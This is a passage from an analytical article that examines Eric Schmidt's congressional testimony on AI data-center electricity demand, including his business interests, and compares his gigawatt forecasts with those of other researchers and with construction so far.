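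Schmidt's written testimony included a section on space and called for "significant federal investment in next-generation space infrastructure" and for policies that favor commercial space companies. Neither the testimony nor the hearing transcript mentions that he was running one. He had taken over Relativity Space, a rocket company, in March 2025, a month before the hearing, and has since linked it to putting data centers in orbit, where they could run on sunlight.

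Schmidt already held his Anthropic stake when he testified. His data center company, Bolt, emerged only in late 2025, so it is more relevant to the "shortage" he described in March 2026 than to the testimony.

These interests partly conflict. Bolt and Anthropic gain from cheap and plentiful power on the ground, while data centers in orbit look better if that power stays scarce. But all of them, along with the fusion companies, become more valuable if people believe that AI will need enormous amounts of electricity.

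The charge that Schmidt was lobbying for his industry is accurate. He spoke throughout of "our industry" and its needs, and once called Silicon Valley "the world I represent". Futurism called him a "wannabe tech overlord", which is more an insult than an argument. Ocasio-Cortez made a more serious objection, that the country was discussing huge investments in energy to supply privately owned infrastructure rather than to lower families' bills. Turk agreed with her that on the current path the costs would reach consumers. When another member asked about prices, Schmidt said he wanted more supply and more competition, but he didn't say who should pay for new infrastructure such as substations.

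Much can be said in Schmidt's favor, though. The chairman had invited him, but several of his answers were unwelcome to the Republican majority. He defended subsidies for renewables, and when a member said renewables couldn't supply steady power, he replied that this was "not correct" once batteries were included. He also criticized tariffs, cuts to research and the treatment of foreign students. He had disclosed a stake in fusion, but the date he gave for it would disappoint most investors.

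A witness with a stake in the matter can still be right. The Electric Power Research Institute, which doesn't sell AI, also expected data centers' share of electricity to grow, perhaps to 9 percent, though electric utilities fund much of its work and gain when demand rises. The simplest way for Schmidt to guard against the charge of self-interest would have been to name the source of the 29 and 67 GW figures, so that the committee could check who had made the estimate and how.

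## How do Schmidt's power figures compare with other forecasts and with what is being built?

Without a source for the 29 and 67 GW figures, the best way to test them is to compare them with numbers from forecasters who explained what they counted. Forecasters define data center demand differently, so the comparison takes some care.

Some forecasts cover the United States and others the world. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, assumed that the United States had half of the world's AI capacity, 5 GW out of 10. Some forecasts count only AI data centers, while others include those that run websites, stream films or mine cryptocurrency. AI accounted for only 15 to 25 percent of US data centers' electricity use in early 2026, according to EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026).

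The measure of power also varies. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses IT power, the capacity that the computing hardware needs. Cooling and other overhead typically add 20 percent for the biggest cloud companies and 40 percent for others. Epoch AI puts average draw at 60 to 80 percent of capacity for large AI sites. A site with 1 GW of IT power and 30 percent overhead can draw 1.3 GW, and if it averages 70 percent of that, it draws 0.91 GW. A headline could give any of these three figures as the site's power.

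Schmidt gave no starting year and didn't say which measure of power he was using. The comparisons below assume that he counted from the start of 2025, included every kind of US data center, and meant the capacity of whole facilities. The last assumption favors him, because if he meant average draw, his 96 GW by 2030 would require about 137 GW of new capacity at a 70 percent load factor.

### The forecasts side by side

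At the hearing where Schmidt testified, Turk cited what he considered the most rigorous estimate available, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, in *One Page Summary of David M. Turk Testimony*. The laboratory projected that data centers' share of US electricity use would rise from 4.4 percent in 2023 to between 6.7 and 12 percent in 2028. It built the estimate up from shipments of chips and other equipment, and EPRI gives the implied growth as 13 to 27 percent a year. At those rates, data centers' consumption would rise from 176 TWh in 2023 to between 324 and 582 TWh in 2028, an average draw of 37 to 66 GW.

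CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* used data from the research firm SemiAnalysis to estimate that more than 80 GW of US data center capacity could open by 2030 and use more than 800 TWh a year. But 80 GW running continuously would use only 701 TWh a year, so the 80 GW probably counts IT power alone. If so, 20 percent overhead would bring it to 96 GW, the same as Schmidt's total.

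RAND, a research organization, forecast much higher demand. *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025) put AI data centers worldwide at 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030, up from 10.7 GW at the start of 2025. Half of the growth to 2027 is 29 GW, which matches Schmidt's figure. RAND is unlikely to be his source, though, because half of the growth to 2030 is 158 GW, which does not match his figure for that year.

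Three forecasts from 2026 reflect another year of construction. EPRI expects data centers to use 9 to 17 percent of US electricity by 2030, or 380 to 790 TWh, compared with 177 to 192 TWh in 2024. For the low figure, EPRI assumes that most projects now under construction open, along with a quarter of those in advanced planning. For the high figure, it assumes that all projects in both groups open, along with 30 percent of those in early planning. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts that US demand will rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 41 GW in 2026 and 66 GW in 2027. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) puts US demand at 64.4 GW in 2025 and 183.2 GW in 2030, using figures from S&P's 451 Research group.

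The Goldman Sachs and 451 Research figures differ by a factor of two, even though both are for a year that had already ended. Much of the gap comes from the load factor. Goldman Sachs assumes that data centers use 70 percent of their capacity, so its 31 GW corresponds to about 45 GW of capacity. The 451 Research figure of 64.4 GW is probably the power that the grid must be ready to supply. It can't be average draw, because 64.4 GW all year would be 564 TWh, about three times EPRI's estimate for 2024. Cryptocurrency mining, which 451 Research includes, accounts for some of the remaining 19 GW gap. The rest may be because 451 Research counts more sites.

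The table puts the growth in each forecast on the same footing by dividing average draw by 0.7 to get capacity.

| Forecast | What it counts | Start and end | Growth in capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, April 2025 | US, all data centers (assumed) | Not given | 29 GW by 2027, 96 GW by 2030 |
| Berkeley Lab, cited by Turk | US, all data centers, average draw | 20 GW (2023) to 37–66 GW (2028) | 24–66 GW |
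| RAND, 2025 | World, AI only, capacity | 11 GW (2025) to 68 GW (2027) and 327 GW (2030) | 57 GW by 2027, 316 GW by 2030 |
| CSIS, 2025 | US, capacity in development, probably IT power | Over 80 GW of additions by 2030 | Over 80 GW |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, 2025 | US, AI only, capacity | 5 GW (2025) to over 50 GW (2030) | Over 45 GW |
| EPRI, 2026 | US, all data centers, average draw | 21 GW (2024) to 43–90 GW (2030) | 32–99 GW |
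| 451 Research, via S&P Global, 2026 | US, including crypto-mining, grid power | 64 GW (2025) to 183 GW (2030) | 119 GW |
| Goldman Sachs, 2026 | US, all data centers, average draw | 31 GW (2025) to 66 GW (2027) | 50 GW |

Schmidt's 29 GW by 2027 was an ordinary forecast in April 2025 but now looks low, since Goldman Sachs expects 50 GW of growth in two years. His 96 GW by 2030 is near the top of EPRI's range but below the 451 Research forecast. If he meant average draw, though, that would mean 137 GW of new capacity, which is more than any US forecast in the table.

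### What has opened so far

Goldman Sachs counted 8.5 GW of new US data center capacity in 2025 and 2.2 GW in the first quarter of 2026, a total of 10.7 GW, or roughly 2 GW less if the count starts at the hearing. It forecast another 11.5 GW for the rest of 2026, which would bring the total to about 22 GW. If that forecast is right, Schmidt's first figure, 29 GW by 2027, is too high if he meant the start of 2027, but the US would probably pass 29 GW well before the end of that year.

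The main reason for doubt is that data centers often open late. Historically, about 72 percent of those due to open within a year have done so on time, and Goldman Sachs expects about 60 percent to do so over the next year and 50 percent over the next two. Shortages of equipment and workers are the most common causes of delay. Local opposition has become another obstacle. According to Data Center Watch, a tracking project cited by S&P Global, opponents blocked or delayed at least $156 billion in projects in 2025.

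It is unclear how much delay the 66 GW forecast for 2027 already allows for. Goldman Sachs describes additions of 13.6 GW in 2026 and 36.3 GW in 2027 as scheduled. But its delay-adjusted forecast for the rest of 2026, plus the first quarter's additions, comes to 13.7 GW, almost the same as the scheduled figure, so the schedule may already be adjusted for delays. If it isn't, and half of the 2027 capacity is late, about 18 GW would still open that year, and growth since the start of 2025 would be about 40 GW.

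Schmidt also told the committee that people were planning 10 GW data centers. Nothing close to that size exists. The largest AI data center in Epoch AI's data from the end of November 2026 is Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis, with 1.246 GW of IT power. With 40 percent overhead, it could draw about 1.7 GW. Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic is next, at 1.037 GW of IT power. Among projects already under construction, Epoch AI expects the largest to be Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, with 2.263 GW of IT power in 2028. Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, and about four-fifths of them should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

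However, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the IT power of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, it would take three doublings, or 30 months, to go from 1,246 MW to 10 GW, reaching that level in mid-2029. But the same trend would produce a site of about 4.3 GW by the spring of 2028, almost twice the size of Fairwater. A data center typically takes 18 to 24 months to build once it has permits, so construction on a site that large would have to start about now to stay on trend.

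Ten gigawatts is closer to the size of a whole building program than to that of a single site. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's Stargate project, with seven US sites, to exceed 9 GW by 2029. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026 and 0.824 GW of IT power by November.

Whether this growth causes the shortage that Schmidt later described depends on how much power is available when demand peaks. CSIS found effectively no spare capacity nationally. It noted that developers installed a record 30 GW of solar in 2024, but the largest US grid operator counts only 13 percent of solar capacity when planning for peaks, which would reduce the 30 GW to about 4 GW. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the grid could free up 76 GW if data centers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent by partly shutting down at peak times, the equivalent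 of about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. The technical problems are significant, and data centers would already be doing this if it were easy.

### The power for one training run

Only part of this electricity goes to training frontier models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster that drew 22 MW, according to EPRI, and the cluster for xAI's Grok 4 could draw about 150 MW. EPRI and Epoch AI projected how much the largest training runs would need from three rates of growth:

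growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in length of run)

The forecast assumes that each year training compute grows 4.2-fold, hardware becomes 33 to 52 percent more efficient, and runs get 10 to 20 percent longer. A longer run spreads the same work over more days, so it draws less power at any one time. With middle values, power demand grows about 2.6-fold a year (4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15)). The largest run would then draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

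Schmidt's 10 GW falls within that range for a single run in 2030. The upper part of the range looks doubtful because it depends on compute growing at the historical rate, with no limit on the supply of power. The run wouldn't need to happen in one place. Google has already trained models across data centers in different metropolitan areas, and Ostrovsky expects developers to link several sites if one power source can't supply enough.

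Estimates of the split between training and serving users vary widely. Epoch AI says AI power demand divides roughly equally among training, experiments and inference (running finished models for users). Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* mentions estimates that inference takes 80 to 90 percent of AI computing power. The higher share may be more typical of companies that serve many users but train few large models. In either case, 96 GW is far more than a handful of training runs would need, since a 5 GW run would use about a twentieth of it, and only for a few months. Most of Schmidt's forecast therefore depends on how much people use AI and how many experiments developers run.

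### The case that the forecasts are inflated

Some energy researchers distrust forecasts of this kind because similar ones have been far too high. A 1999 Forbes article, "Dig More Coal – The PCs Are Coming", projected that the digital economy would use half of the electric grid's power within a decade. A presentation from NASEO, the association of state energy officials, compares that projection with data centers' actual share of US electricity in 2010, which was about 2 percent. The digital economy includes more than data centers, but the rest of it did not use enough electricity to make the forecast correct.

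Jonathan Koomey was among the researchers who challenged the 1999 claim at the time. Koomey (2026) makes a similar case about AI in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*, a guide produced with the energy group GridLab. Forecasters have to guess both how much computing people will want and how efficiently machines will supply it. They may also be counting the same project several times, since developers ask more than one utility for power. Koomey advises officials to check "amazing factoids" about computing before repeating them, which applies to the 99 percent figure Schmidt gave Congress.

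London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) explains why developers and utilities have little reason to correct the double counting. Requesting power costs a developer little until it signs a contract. Regulated utilities earn a return on what they build, so they gain from high forecasts, while other customers may have to pay for unneeded plants. A grid software executive quoted by CIO Dive said utilities receive five to ten requests for every project that developers will build.

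London Economics also tested the forecasts against the supply of chips. It added up published forecasts from grid operators and utilities covering 77 percent of the US power sector, using the lowest version where several existed. In those forecasts, data center demand grows by 57 GW from 2025 through 2030. Each AI chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, needs about 1,500 watts in 2025 and 1,750 watts by 2030, so the growth would require 5.8 million chips a year. London Economics assumed that chip production grows 10.7 percent a year, well above the 6.1 percent of the past decade. That would provide enough chips for 63 GW of new data centers worldwide. The United States would need 90 percent of them, though it now accounts for slightly less than half of global chip demand. By the same method, Schmidt's 96 GW would require about one and a half times the world's supply.

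This objection depends on a growth rate of 10.7 percent, which is far too low for AI chips. A total of 63 GW over six years at that rate implies only 7 or 8 GW for the entire world in 2025, less than the 8.5 GW that Goldman Sachs counted in the United States alone. Epoch AI estimates that global AI capacity reached about 30 GW by the end of that year, while EPRI and Epoch AI had assumed about 10 GW at the start. Some of the increase may reflect better counting, but chipmakers clearly supplied more than 8 GW. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which warns that customers will pay for speculative power projects, commissioned the London Economics study.

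The evidence of double counting is stronger, but it casts only limited doubt on Schmidt's totals. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Most Data Center Power Requests May Never Materialize* (2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that utilities and grid operators will commit to only 28 percent of the 1,066 GW that developers are requesting. That is still about 300 GW, roughly three times Schmidt's 96 GW, though some of it may open after 2030.

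Koomey also points out that total US electricity use rose by only 2.1 percent in 2024 and 2.4 percent in 2025, after no growth from 2018 to 2023. In *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association*, Koomey (2026) showed that just one of four major Ohio utility areas has had significant growth, and argued that explosive growth is local. He is right about the national totals, but they are compatible with Schmidt's first figure. At a 70 percent load factor, 29 GW over three years adds about 1.4 percent a year to US electricity use. Reaching 96 GW by 2030 would require data centers alone to add about 2.4 percent a year, as much as the whole economy added in 2025.

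Recent forecasts have so far been too low, unlike the 1999 forecast, which was too high. In June 2025, 451 Research expected US data centers to need 58 GW by the end of the year, but they needed 64.4 GW. It has since raised its 2030 forecast from 117.1 GW to 183.2 GW. EPRI's projections are about 60 percent higher than its 2024 projections. These upward revisions are weak evidence, since forecasters can all overestimate at the same time, but the 2025 figure is actual demand.

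### Does efficiency save power?

Sceptics can also point to rapid gains in efficiency. Google cut the energy needed for a Gemini prompt 33-fold in a year, according to S&P Global. The usual reply, which must be true for Schmidt's forecasts to hold, is that people use so much more computing when it gets cheaper that total energy consumption rises.

The record for training fits that reply. AI hardware has become about 40 percent more efficient each year, yet the power used by the largest training runs has roughly doubled annually. Use of the models has also grown quickly, with Ostrovsky reporting that ChatGPT went from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026. Coding agents also use far more energy than a short chat.

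None of this proves that efficiency caused the growth, because investors were also putting large sums into AI, and demand might have risen anyway. The saving on each Gemini prompt would reduce total energy use unless people sent more than 33 times as many prompts or moved to tasks that need much more computation. EPRI acknowledges that efficiency gains have restrained data centers' electricity use before, but it expects them to fall short this time, at least in the near term. Data centers used about 2 percent of US electricity in both 2010 and 2020, but according to Koomey their share more than doubled in the next three years.
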